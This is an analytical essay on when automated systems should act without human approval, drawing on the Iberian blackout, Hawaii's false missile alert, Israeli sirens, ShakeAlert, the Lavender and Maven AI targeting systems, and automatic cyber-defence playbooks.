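ENTSO-E concludes that the automatic cuts could not stop the blackout because it was driven by overvoltage. Bialek argues that they made it worse. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, so disconnecting it raised the voltage. The lines also carried even less current, which raised the voltage further, and more generators dropped out. ENTSO-E's chain of causes includes the reactive power that customers stopped absorbing, which supports Bialek's view that the cuts pushed the voltage up. The cuts probably hastened a blackout that would have happened anyway.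 They can't have started the collapse, because about 2,000 MW of generation had already been lost and the voltage was climbing fast.

The frequency really had fallen, and the relays worked as designed. But the reason generation is missing can't be identified from low frequency alone. If power stations have frozen, cutting demand can help the rest meet what remains, but if stations are disconnecting because of high voltage, it can cause more of them to disconnect.

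In Spain, a faster way of lowering the voltage might have helped in the last 22 seconds before the relays acted. More authority for operators, which those in Ohio already had, would not have helped, and neither would the larger load cuts that saved Texas. Shunt reactors lower voltage, but only about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, and people could not connect the rest in time because they had to switch the reactors by hand. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, also found that Spain made little use of automatic switching for such equipment.

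Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argues that equipment of this kind can't replace the continuous voltage control that certain power stations must provide. It has an interest in arguing this, since it puts more of the responsibility on the generating companies. ENTSO-E found that some conventional power stations fell short of their obligations, but also that the rules set no standard for how quickly they should respond and no financial penalty for failing. In April 2026, according to Bialek, the Spanish regulator opened investigations into both the grid operator and power companies.

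*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects some commentators' claims that the blackout was caused by renewable energy itself or by a lack of heavy spinning machines to steady the frequency. Bialek agrees that there were enough spinning machines, but thinks Spain expanded wind and solar power without adapting its controls. Portugal already required wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and had no voltage problem until the collapse in Spain brought down Portugal's grid too. Spain has since begun to authorise renewable plants to help control voltage.

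ENTSO-E wants grid operators to modernise their automatic defences to account for fast changes in voltage. Relays could connect reactors when the voltage gets too high, before generators start to disconnect. The relays that cut off customers could also check local voltage and start with areas where it is low. This would be harder to design than the present frequency-based rule, because frequency is much the same across the grid, while voltage can be dangerously high in one province and normal in the next. It would also change which customers lose power, so the companies would have to revise their disconnection lists as well as their relays.

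## Public warnings sent from prepared templates

Authorities can send a public warning on weaker evidence than they would need to cut power, because a warning has little effect until people act on it, while a power cut harms people even when it is necessary for the grid. They write much of the text beforehand to save time. On 13 January 2018, an officer in Hawaii picked a prepared message from a list and warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. No missile was coming, and a correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones.

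### The drill in Hawaii

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had been preparing for a North Korean attack since April 2017. If a missile was launched, US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, would telephone the agency's warning centre, where staff would follow a 20-step checklist. They had five minutes for the first steps, which included sounding the sirens and sending alerts to phones, television and radio. In the state's own inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, Oliveira (2018) counts 26 successful practice runs.

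Wiley (2018) reconstructs the morning of the false alert in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, written for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks. The night supervisor ran an unannounced drill during the 8 am shift change because responding then would be difficult. The day supervisor had heard about the drill but thought it was only for the night shift, so nobody supervised the day officers. At 8:05 the night supervisor called them, pretending to be Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also contained "this is not a drill", a sentence from the script for a real alert.

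Three officers heard the recording over a speakerphone. The officer at the alert terminal later said he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". He opened a drop-down menu that mixed test messages with live ones, and chose the live missile alert. The confirmation prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", was worded the same as for a test. He clicked "yes", and the alert went out at 8:07.

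The click that sent Hawaii's false missile alert was the last human decision before the alert reached the public. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told the Senate that most broadcasters and all four national phone companies in Hawaii had passed it on within seconds. The system gives them no discretion to question an alert. Some broadcasters had not set their equipment to forward such messages automatically, and the planned remedy was to change that setting.

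### A slip or a mistaken belief

The officer's statement implies that he chose the item he wanted. On the day of the alert, however, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency (2018) described it as a routine internal test that had gone out statewide, which suggested that someone had clicked the wrong item. Wiley could not fully judge the officer's credibility because the officer refused to speak to the FCC, but noted that the officer had correctly recalled hearing "this is not a drill". The FCC accepted in its final report that he believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. Oliveira adds that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and that the agency fired him.

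The right remedy depends on which account is correct. Oliveira recommended a prompt that names the "Real World Ballistic Missile Alert", which could stop someone who meant to send a test. A person who believes a missile is coming would still click "yes". Giving the live screen a different colour, another common suggestion, would not stop that person either.

A second officer would have been a better safeguard. McGinnis says a second sign-off would have prevented the alert, because only one officer misunderstood the drill. *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a wider review for the governor, found that some shifts required two people but others did not, and that the software did not enforce the requirement. The check would have taken little time with colleagues in the same room. However, all three officers relied on the same telephone call. If they had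 all missed the word "exercise", a second sign-off would not have helped, and only a separate check with Pacific Command could have exposed the error.

### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The staff discovered the mistake almost at once, when their own phones sounded. By 8:10 the agency's director had told Pacific Command that there was no launch, which Pacific Command already knew. The rest of the delay had other causes:

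| Time (am) | Minutes | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| 8:07–8:12 | 5 | Recognised the error and stopped further transmission |
| 8:12–8:26 | 14 | Contacted counties and broadcasters, and posted on social media |
| 8:26–8:31 | 5 | Chose a type of message and consulted federal officials |
| 8:31–8:45 | 14 | Wrote and sent the correction |

The software had a cancel command. The officer who had sent the alert did not respond when a colleague told him to use it, so another colleague took over his mouse. Cancelling kept the alert from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range, but it did not remove the alert from phones that already displayed it or send an all-clear.

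The agency needed a new message for that, and it had no template. The television and radio version of the alert had included the line "We will announce when the threat has ended," but nobody had prepared the announcement. Hara found that the plan also had no procedure for what to send if a real missile was intercepted or landed harmlessly, so the gap would have mattered even after a true alert. The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear". Oliveira concludes that the delay would not have happened if they had developed one in the preceding two months.

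Investigators disagree about whether the staff knew they could issue a correction on their own authority. Oliveira writes that they mistakenly believed they had to consult FEMA, the federal emergency agency that runs the platform for distributing alerts. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) reports that the staff said they knew they did not need permission but wanted advice because the original alert was so serious. The Inspector General reports that FEMA asked a state official to amend an account that said the agency had acted "after getting authorization". The original wording fits Oliveira's version better.

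Either way, the consultation was short. The agency's first call to FEMA, at 8:26, went unanswered. The second got through at 8:30, and everyone agreed on the type of message after 45 seconds. Doubt about authority may have made people hesitate earlier, but the calls account for at most five of the 38 minutes.

With a template for corrections, the staff could have sent one with the cancellation at 8:12, 33 minutes earlier than they did. Because they had no template, the false alarm lasted far longer than the officer's choice alone made inevitable. A template would have helped whatever the cause of the false alert, whereas a better prompt deals with only one cause. Until the correction went out, people had to learn elsewhere that the alert was false. The agency posted the news on Twitter at 8:20, but only people who looked there saw it, and the governor did not share the post until 8:24 because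 he did not know his password. Callers jammed the agency's telephone lines.

Sending a ready-made correction during a real attack would bring people out of shelter, so the correction should require a check as strict as the one for the alert. In Hawaii, waiting for the director's exchange with Pacific Command would have delayed the correction only until 8:10.

### New rules for alerts and drills

The agency created a template for correcting false alerts and now requires two qualified officers to validate every alert and test. Supervisors must receive advance notice of drills. According to KALW's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018), the FCC recommended dropping "this is not a drill" from exercises and sending corrections over the same systems as the false alert.

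Other places had the same gap as Hawaii. In early 2018, 1,030 state and local authorities could send alerts through FEMA's platform, using commercial software. FEMA had recommended, but not required, that vendors let users preview and cancel messages. The Inspector General reports that Monterey Park, California, sent a live message instead of a test and found that its software could not cancel it. FEMA agreed to write the critical functions into its agreements with the authorities.

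### Israel's sirens

Israel has to issue warnings much faster than Hawaii planned to. An official interviewed in The Media Line's *Missile Barrage, Endless Sirens* says the Home Front Command, the military's civil defence branch, gives people 15 to 90 seconds to reach shelter, depending on where they live. Missiles from Iran fly further, so the command can often send an earlier notice to phones. Fabian (2026), in *IDF operational factors rather than technical issues responsible for shorter than usual*, reports that these notices came one to three minutes before the sirens during attacks in March.

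Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) write in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that a radar detection in Israel can trigger a warning "with no human in the chain". This may be true when the danger is clear, but Israeli accounts also describe people making decisions. The Times of Israel's *Behind Israel's rocket warnings, an alarmingly complex system* describes an automatic response, but adds that soldiers may decide whether to sound the alarm when the predicted impact area only touches the edge of a city. The official told The Media Line that the system has automatic, semi-automatic and manual modes. The Jerusalem Post reports that the command has to decide whether to activate the sirens for Iranian missiles, and that private Telegram channels often publish the warning first.

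These accounts may all be correct, because they concern different weapons. A rocket fired from nearby leaves little time to decide, while a missile from Iran leaves more. It seems that a standing rule covers the obvious cases and people decide the doubtful ones.

Delaying an automated warning can make it more accurate. In The Times of Israel's *IDF officer lays out Code Red siren dilemmas*, an officer explains that soldiers learn of a rocket launch after five seconds, with a first estimate of the target area, and that more radars narrow the area five seconds later. Waiting for the narrower estimate, a choice made in advance, avoids alarming people who are not in danger but gives those who are less time to reach shelter. Israel National News reports that sirens for attacks from Lebanon sound between 15 and 90 seconds after detection, and that hundreds of people have been hurt in recent years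 because they could not reach shelter in time.

Smaller warning zones also reduce unnecessary alarms. Israel had 25 zones in 2006 and has about 1,700 today, according to This is Beirut's *In Israel, an Alert System Upgraded with Every New War*. If the zones had equal populations and each rocket set off one zone, an average resident would now hear about 1/68 as many alarms from the same attacks. The real reduction is smaller because one attack can set off many zones and the command adds a safety margin around the predicted impact.

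### ShakeAlert's false earthquake

ShakeAlert, the US Geological Survey's earthquake early-warning system, sends alerts without human approval because there is no time for it. Sensors detect an earthquake near its source, and computers alert people further away before strong shaking reaches them. Strong shaking travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so it takes about 29 seconds to reach a city 100 kilometres away. If detection and delivery took 10 seconds (an invented figure), people there would have 19 seconds to take cover. If a seismologist first spent 20 seconds checking the data, the alert would arrive after the strong shaking had started.

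On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned people of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The alert reached phones as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area. The system's operations lead told KQED that this was its first completely false alert, although earlier alerts had reached too many people.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the error to data from five seismometers. Faulty communications produced false readings from three of them, a fourth had malfunctioned, and the fifth had picked up noise in a town. Because three stations shared a fault, the five readings were weaker confirmation than five independent ones would have been. If each station had a one-in-100 chance of a false reading at a given moment, five independent stations would all be wrong together once in 10 billion moments. If three of them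 depended on one link with the same failure rate, all five would be wrong together once in a million moments, or 10,000 times as often.

The USGS plans to improve how its software recognises false signals while still requiring very fast alerts. Adding a person would make the alerts too slow, but a computer might be able to check almost instantly whether the stations share a communications link.

### When a false alarm is cheap to reverse

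The usual argument for automatic warnings is that a mistaken one does little harm and is easy to withdraw. By the earlier formula, if a missed attack or earthquake is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, a system should send a warning whenever the probability of a real event is above about 1%.

A false alarm in the Golan Heights shows how warnings differ from weapons. Ynet's *False alarm triggers sirens in Golan Heights in first since November* reports that sirens sounded and Israel's Iron Dome fired interceptors at objects the military had mistaken for hostile aircraft. Residents could leave their shelters once the alarm was over, but if one of the objects had been a friendly jet, like the Tornado over Kuwait, nobody could have undone a hit. So sirens and interceptors can need different thresholds even when they use the same radar data.

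Unlike a missile or a relay, a warning also lets the people who receive it choose how to respond. They can look outside, ask a neighbour or ignore it, though people with 15 seconds to reach shelter have little time to check.

How hard it is to reverse a false alert depends on the alert itself and on how people can learn that it was false. People who take cover after a false earthquake alert soon notice that the ground has not shaken, so the alert partly corrects itself. People in Hawaii could not tell whether a missile was still on its way, so they needed an official message. The agency could in principle reverse the alert, but it had not prepared to do so.

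A false siren can presumably also cause injuries that no correction can undo. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm in war, includes a report that several people in Israel were hurt on their way to shelters during an attack and that others were treated for anxiety.

### The cost of repeated false alarms

False alarms may also make people less likely to obey the next warning, even if they are cancelled promptly. Suppose that a warning would save 100 lives in an attack if everyone obeyed it. A system that detects 90% of attacks and raises no false alarms would save an average of 90 lives per attack. A more sensitive system detects 95% but raises ten false alarms between attacks, each of which leads another 1% of people to ignore sirens. By the next attack, 10% of people would ignore them, so the system would save an average of only about 86 lives.

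Israel has had several kinds of false alarm. Israel National News' *Sirens in Jerusalem and central Israel were false alarm* (2026) reports one from 3 March, when the military misidentified an aircraft. Arab News' *Israeli military says hostile aircraft sirens in north were false alarm* (2026) reports another from 26 May. Israel National News also reported that in June 2025, a day after a ceasefire with Iran, a test reached the public, as in Hawaii, when a fault during an internal check sent phones a notice to expect missile alarms. These reports can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate because they don't include the number of genuine alerts.

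Officials are concerned about losing public trust, but they offer little measurement of the loss. Hara writes that the false missile alert "severely degraded" public trust in Hawaii's agency and its warning systems. The Israeli official told The Media Line that the command had narrowed its early warnings partly to stay credible. She also said that some people leave shelters early or keep driving, but that she saw no clear sign of a general decline in compliance. As a military official, she has reason to say this, but compliance may have held up because Israelis hear many true alarms, whereas people in Hawaii have had no true missile alert. She also said that a nearby hit reminds people why they should obey.

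A more cautious system may also fail to warn people of a real attack. Airwars also describes an Iranian missile that struck a residential square in Israel without any sirens, because the air force's equipment had failed to detect it correctly. Three people were lightly hurt. Narrower zones and checks for shared faults can reduce false alarms without requiring stronger evidence of an attack, so they are safer than raising the threshold.

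## Machine-generated target lists approved by officers

If an army's software wrongly marks a person as a militant, a bomb may destroy that person's house with the family inside, whereas a false siren usually does little harm to those who run to a shelter. Armies therefore say they leave the decision to an officer. The software, known as a *decision-support system*, proposes targets or ways of striking them, and the officer approves or rejects each proposal.

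Officers approve targets from a machine-generated list much as the president chooses from a set of strike options, but how long they can spend on each target depends mainly on how many approvals commanders want that day. An incoming missile or a failing power grid leaves a fixed amount of time to respond, whereas a building on a target list will usually still be there tomorrow.

### Limits set before the officer sees the list

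Some systems score people by how closely they resemble known militants. Engineers train the software on records of those militants, and it learns which features they share. Others search satellite images and drone video for vehicles, buildings or equipment. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the American system Maven turned an observed threat into a plan, assessed the available forces and gave the commander options for a strike.

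The people who write the system's rules make three decisions before an officer sees the target list. They define who counts as a target, for example whether a police officer employed by an armed group's government is a militant. They set the score a person needs to get onto the list, and how many civilian deaths officers may accept in a strike. An officer who can only accept or reject an item is doing what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring, and may not know that somebody lowered the required score the day before.

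### The 2024 investigation of Lavender

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of an Israeli system called Lavender. Transcend Media Service's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reprints it. Abraham relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Fortune (2024) could not verify their accounts, and the Israeli military disputes the description that follows.

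According to the officers, Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be fighters for Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Four of the six said that it marked about 37,000 people at one stage. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the list without asking why Lavender had marked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence.

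For junior militants, the officers said, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women. One officer, whom the article calls B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike also required an estimate of civilian deaths. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) adds one officer's claim that the limit rose and fell, and was once as low as five.

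Another system, "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people on the list and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered their family home. Approval could therefore be out of date by the time of the strike. The investigation reports that bombs sometimes hit a house when the target was not inside, because officers had not checked the target's location in real time.

The testimony of six people with first-hand experience is hard to dismiss, but not all six support every figure, and the 20-second figure comes from B. alone. The Guardian attributes that remark and another, about the machine working "coldly", to two different officers, while the original article attributes both to B., so the number of quotations does not show how many witnesses there were. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later podcast, Abraham says that he needs at least three sources for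 a claim that rests only on testimony. He also says that The New York Times later confirmed the allowance of up to 20 civilians.

### What 90% accuracy means

If the sample was representative of the longest list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it did not belong there. Later articles have misreported this figure. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* calls it a 10% false positive rate, and Mackiewicz's *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (2026) gives a rate of 10–20%. A false-positive rate is the share of non-militants whom the system wrongly marks. At 10%, Lavender would have marked some 227,000 non-militants. The 3,700 errors correspond to a rate of about 0.16%. As with the friendly aircraft among Patriot's alarms, even a very low false-positive rate would put thousands of the wrong people on the list.

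A random sample of 300 would put the share of errors between roughly 7% and 13%, so sampling error is a fairly small problem. The definition of a militant matters more. A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they had trained it partly on data from civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted such a worker as a correct result. Before the war, US and Israeli officials put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000 people, but a list of 37,000 that was 90% accurate would contain 33,300 militants. Either the definition was broad or the list included several thousand members of Islamic Jihad.

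B. also said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked at a lower threshold. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20,000 people score above a high threshold and 95% of them are militants. Officers then lower the threshold until the list reaches 37,000 people, of whom 90% are militants. Only 84% of the 17,000 added people are militants, so the additions account for 2,700 of the list's 3,700 errors. Whoever lowers the threshold has far more influence over how many wrong people the army bombs than an officer with 20 seconds per name. That person need not be senior. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

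### The Israeli military's reply

Israel's military, the IDF, told The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it weighs military advantage against civilian harm for each target instead of by category. IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani said an intelligence officer and a field commander must both approve every target, according to a UPI report carried by SpaceWar.

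Much of the IDF's statement could be true even if the officers are right. A directive can require an independent examination, and staff under pressure can still cut it to 20 seconds. Commanders can treat a limit of 15 deaths as a ceiling and still judge each strike below it, or as an allowance that they use without further thought. One officer told The Guardian that in practice "the proportionality criterion did not exist". Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the newspaper that no number set for a whole category of targets can be lawful in every case. The IDF implies in its statement that it accepts this principle, so the dispute is about what officers did.

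It is harder to accept the denial that any software predicts who is a militant. Abraham obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service. The speaker described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, though he stressed that people make the decisions. In November 2023 the IDF acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database. The lecture is an official's description of his own unit's work, though it does not show how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

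### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts find objects in drone footage. The current version, the Maven Smart System built by the American company Palantir, combines satellite images, intelligence and troop positions to help staff choose targets. US forces used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

US officials confirm that they use Maven, but neither they nor Palantir disclose how long people take to approve a target or what evidence they check. A spokesman for US Central Command said that AI helps soldiers make "smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*. Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (2026) reports that the deputy defence secretary called for Maven to be integrated across the forces, and that Palantir says people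 control the selection and approval of every target. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, according to Newsmax.

The figures come mostly from journalists and researchers. Republic World reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, put the pace after three weeks at 300 to 500 a day. Neither figure shows how many of the targets Maven proposed. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book about Maven, says that adding language models such as Anthropic's Claude raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she describes an artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with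 little idea why the software had flagged each item.

Anthropic demanded that the military not use Claude for fully automated strikes. Newsmax reports that the Pentagon objected and considered other suppliers.

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say it killed at least 168 people, most of them children. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the building had been inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall was built between them at some point between 2013 and 2016. These facts do not establish whether software or a person chose the building. If the choice came from an old record of the compound, an officer would have needed a recent image and time to compare it with the record to catch the error.

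Evidence from earlier use is also limited. *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), finds that civilian harm in Somalia rose after US forces introduced Maven there in December 2017, and that there is no evidence the software reduced it. Maven may not have caused the rise, since the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. The number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified.

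### Seconds per target

At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, reports Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. Whether it does depends on staffing as well as speed:

seconds per item = 3,600 × officers on duty / items per hour

Republic World reports that in exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had taken 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Suppose ten of the 20 are on duty at all times and only review targets. The last row of the table uses a goal NDTV describes, of classifying 1,000 objects as friend or foe within an hour.

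| Pace | Items per hour | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| 300 a day | 12.5 | 48 minutes |
| 500 a day | 21 | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 42 | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 208 | 3 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 1,000 | 36 seconds |

In 36 seconds, an officer could tell whether a voice is male. Three minutes might be enough to compare the coordinates with a list of schools and hospitals, and 14 minutes might be enough to study a recent image as well. Reading the intelligence file, finding a source that did not pass through the software and identifying who else is in the building might take 30 minutes. These durations are guesses. Ten officers could do the 30-minute check for 300 targets a day, but 1,000 targets would need 21 officers on duty and 5,000 would need 104. An army could find 104 officers, but it would lose some of the saving that made the software attractive.

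B.'s figures suggest that lack of time was not the only problem. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take less than 17 minutes, while an eight-hour shift would allow nearly ten minutes for each. He may have had a lot of other work, but he also said that commanders had shouted for more targets and that staff had stopped checking further because Lavender was usually right.

A longer check would probably have been worthwhile even if it held back many correct entries. In the earlier formula for judging a human check, suppose that 90% of entries are correct (p = 0.9) and that officers catch 60% of the wrong ones. If bombing the wrong home is ten times as bad as leaving a junior militant alone for now, the check does more good than harm as long as it holds back fewer than two-thirds of the correct entries. Air defence crews cannot safely dismiss so many true alarms, but a target that an officer rejects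 can return to the list later with better evidence.

### Extending human control to advice

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that decision-support systems need meaningful human control as much as autonomous weapons do. One purpose of human control is to catch failures that the machine cannot detect. An officer who signs every approval but has no means of checking it cannot catch them, so the signature provides only a "procedural façade of control".

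They distinguish two ways in which time can run short. In nuclear early warning the shortage is inherent, because nobody can slow the missile. AI might detect a launch sooner, but people would have to verify its report, since even a rare mistake could be catastrophic, and that could take up all the minutes saved. In Gaza, if the press accounts are right, the shortage was induced, because superiors expected officers to keep up with the machine. One source told Abraham in 2023 that the army judged staff by how many targets they generated. Amoroso and colleagues add that officers can blame the software if they wrongly accept its advice, but may take the blame personally if they wrongly override it.

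They adapt a condition that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 for autonomous weapons. Under their version, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system's findings are true, carefully judge its recommendations, foresee the likely effects of acting on them, and filter its advice. To that end, they want interfaces that slow high-stakes decisions, a clear division of responsibility along the chain of command, and training that teaches scepticism. They would prefer a treaty, but see national military manuals as a more realistic start.

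Slowing the interface is a good remedy when the shortage of time is induced, but it would do harm when the shortage is inherent, so designers need to know which kind they face.

The legal argument about Gaza is less secure. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that Israel broke the law of war, but they take their facts from the disputed press reports. They argue that an army using a list with a known 10% error rate is virtually certain to hit people it may not attack. This is true of any long list, including one that people compile by hand. With a 5% error rate, a list of 37,000 would contain 1,850 mistakes. The stronger objection is that the army could have checked more carefully and chose not to, but whether it holds depends on what officers did.

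### The case for the lists

Defenders of these systems can argue that an officer with a good list sees more evidence than one without it. GZERO Media reports that more than 179 data feeds flow into Maven, far more than a person could follow. Human judgement can also be worse than the software's. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

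A system that helps officers locate targets may still not show who is there. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who says they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven helped the commander find the vehicle but did not show who was inside.

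The IDF's main defence is that it checks targets at other stages. If analysts had already spent hours on a person, 20 seconds might be enough for a last confirmation. In earlier wars, Israeli officers put each such target through a long process that ended with a legal adviser's approval. But Abraham's sources say that the army gave up this process for junior militants. A field commander's later approval, like a second sign-off in Hawaii, would help only if it were based on different evidence.

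### Records that would settle the dispute

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the evidence points to the IDF prioritising speed over accuracy, but that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to its systems. That access could be limited to an inspector bound by secrecy, who could answer most of the questions from the approval logs if they record when officers opened each item, which files they read and when they decided. If B.'s account is typical, the logs will show that officers spent about 20 seconds on each item and hardly used the underlying intelligence.

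The number of rejections would also help show whether the check works. An officer who catches 60% of the errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct entries would reject 78 entries from a list of 1,000 with 100 errors. If the log contains only five rejections, either the list was much better than the army's own sample suggested or the check was not working. Drills with planted errors, like those suggested earlier for testing competence, would show which explanation was right.

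Other records, such as those of every change to the threshold, the definition staff used to check the sample, and any orders that set a quota, would show who made the decisions that officers inherited. If commanders sometimes refused strikes that were within the limit on civilian deaths, they treated it as a maximum, but if they never did, they probably treated any number of deaths within it as acceptable. Comparing predicted deaths with later counts would show whether the estimates were reliable.

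For Maven, the Pentagon could start by releasing the number of strikes the software assisted and the unpublished results of its second review of the 2019 attack in Syria. Mackiewicz proposes after-action reports and independent boards to investigate every failure involving AI. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* argues that allied governments should agree now on which judgements must remain human, and should use the same technology to improve oversight. Logging how long an officer looked at each target would be an inexpensive first step, since the software can already process 5,000 targets a day.

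## Cyber defences and AI agents acting on standing permissions

When an intruder gets into a company's network, the person who could judge the evidence may be asleep or busy with another alert. Security teams therefore write *playbooks*, which are pre-authorised responses. When an alert meets a stated condition, the software cuts a machine off from the network, disables a user's account or blocks traffic from an address. Unlike air strikes, these actions are normally reversible, so staff can let the software act first and examine the evidence afterwards.

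### From alert to isolation in 128 seconds

Microsoft describes how its Defender software responded to an intrusion at QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker.

| Time | Seconds since first alert | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | 0 | Two separate detectors flag the activity |
| 09:25:02 | 102 | Defender decides to isolate the computer |
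| 09:25:16 | 116 | Defender starts the isolation playbook |
| 09:25:28 | 128 | The computer loses all connections except to Defender |

Defender spent most of this time combining the alerts and choosing a response. It detected no sign that the attacker had reached other machines, so it isolated only this one. Analysts had 14 seconds to stop it between the decision and the start of the playbook, so this was in effect a standing rule. Their control came afterwards, when they could study the incident and reconnect the computer. If they do nothing, the isolation ends automatically after a set period, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*. This keeps a forgotten employee from being cut off indefinitely, but it could also reconnect a compromised machine that nobody has examined.

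Microsoft credits the isolation with stopping the attack before it could spread. But the attacker's code was already running when the first alert came, and nobody can know what it would have done without the isolation.

Microsoft also says that it keeps these isolations at 99% precision, meaning that 99 in 100 isolated devices really are compromised. By the earlier formula, isolation is then right unless cutting off a healthy machine is more than 99 times as bad as leaving a compromised one connected. It is safe to assume that cutting off one office computer is not that harmful, but cutting off a server that holds a hospital's records might be. The feature currently covers only workstations.

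### Sorting actions by reversibility and reach

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses the term "action envelope" for the set of actions that a machine may take at speed. An accountable person defines the envelope in advance, and it contains only actions that the organisation can reverse quickly enough for a mistake to be tolerable. Any other action must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.

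Ghanem sorts actions by the harm a mistake would do, how easily people can undo it, how little time there is, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could manipulate the evidence. Reversibility matters most. The table shows some of his examples, with an added column for the people a mistake would affect.

| Action | Who a mistake affects | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Rank alerts and remove duplicates | Nobody directly | Machine alone |
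| Block an address until a set time | Anyone using that address | Machine, subject to veto |
| Isolate a live server, with tested automatic restoration | Everyone who uses the server | Machine, subject to veto |
| Isolate a live server without it | Everyone who uses the server, probably for longer | Person approves first |
| Retrain the detection software | Potentially every user | Accountable owner, then a person approves |

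The number of people affected should have its own limit. Disabling one account for half an hour loses half an hour of one person's work, so disabling 4,000 accounts for the same time loses 2,000 hours. It may also lock out the administrators needed to restore the other accounts, which would make the action much harder to reverse than disabling a single account.

### How fast attackers move

The argument for letting software act first rests on the speed of attacks. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Some criminals specialise in breaking into networks and hand over access to another group, which may encrypt the victim's data for ransom. The median time from break-in to hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. No analyst could assess an alert in that time,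 and Defender's 128 seconds would also have been too slow.

But the interval shrank largely because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. After the hand-over, the second group still has to find something worth stealing or encrypting before it can do damage. In one case investigated by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an attacker used AI agents to carry out an intrusion over ten hours. The company estimated that people would have needed about two weeks, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026). Even ten hours leaves time for a person to decide to disconnect a server.

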